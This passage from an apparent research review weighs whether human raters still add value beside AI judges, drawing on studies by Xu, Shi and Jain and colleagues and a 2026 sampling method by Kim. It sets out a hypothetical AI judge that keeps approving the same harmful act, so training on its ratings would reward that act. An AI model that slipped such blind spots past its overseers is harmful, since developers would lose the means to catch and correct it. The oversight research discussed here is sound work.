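The "unassisted" raters may have had some help from AI. Xu and colleagues let them search for information with AI tools, provided they did not rely on the tools entirely. Shi and colleagues do not know whether their raters used the internet. If some raters consulted a chatbot, their errors would be more like a model's, and the studies would understate what people can contribute by themselves.

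Better human raters could also change the results. None of the studies used specialists, who would probably do much better on the graduate-level science questions in Xu and colleagues' set. Even lay raters improved with practice in Jain and colleagues' study, where the average accuracy of individual raters rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. But the AI raters in all three studies are weaker than the best models of December 2026, and a stronger model leaves people with fewer errors to correct.

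### Will human corrections still matter?

The share of cases on which only the human is right cannot exceed the AI's error rate. On the factual questions that Xu and colleagues excluded, people could have raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points. As models improve, the possible gain from human judgement will be this small on more tasks.

The remaining corrections will also be harder to find. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right on about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong and wrong on about 24% of the items that it got right. If those rates held in every batch, sending a batch to people would help only if Sonnet was wrong on more than about 39% of it. Sonnet was wrong on 35% of all items, so a router only had to find batches with an error rate slightly above average. If a future model was wrong on 2% of items and the two human rates stayed the same, the router would have to find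 batches with an error rate about 20 times the average.

Xu and colleagues reply that human judgement is "most irreplaceable" in the few cases where only people are right. None of the three studies tests this claim, because they all count every error equally. The claim is plausible if the AI's errors are concentrated in one kind of harmful behaviour. Suppose an AI judge is right about 99.9% of a million actions, but most of its 1,000 errors are approvals of the same harmful act. Developers who used that judge to train a new model would reward the act, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not reveal the errors.

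Jain and colleagues give other reasons to keep people involved. A model that is better on average may still fail unexpectedly on particular problems. On questions about what people want, the right answer is defined by human preferences, which change. These arguments suggest that average accuracy is the wrong measure for deciding whether people are still needed, though neither shows that the lay raters in these studies would catch the failures that matter.

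If missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, a person's answer can be useful without replacing the AI's. An overseer could treat a human objection as a reason to investigate, so a mistaken objection would lead only to an unnecessary second check. The overseer would still have to decide which cases people see. Sending them only the cases where the AI is unsure would leave out those where it is confidently wrong, so people should also review some cases chosen at random.

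*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a method for planning such checks when the aim is to evaluate a model overall. An AI judge rates every output and people rate a sample, drawn more heavily from the kinds of output where the AI's ratings predict human ratings poorly. This method doesn't need a router that can spot individual errors, but it treats human ratings as the standard, which becomes harder to defend as the AI surpasses the raters.

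Jain and colleagues expect the same difficulty in research on complementarity, because experts may no longer be able to tell whether the person or the AI was right. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can check even when they could not have found the answer themselves. The evidence-only experiment is an early version of this idea, but trained fact-checkers could still establish whether the sentences it used were accurate.
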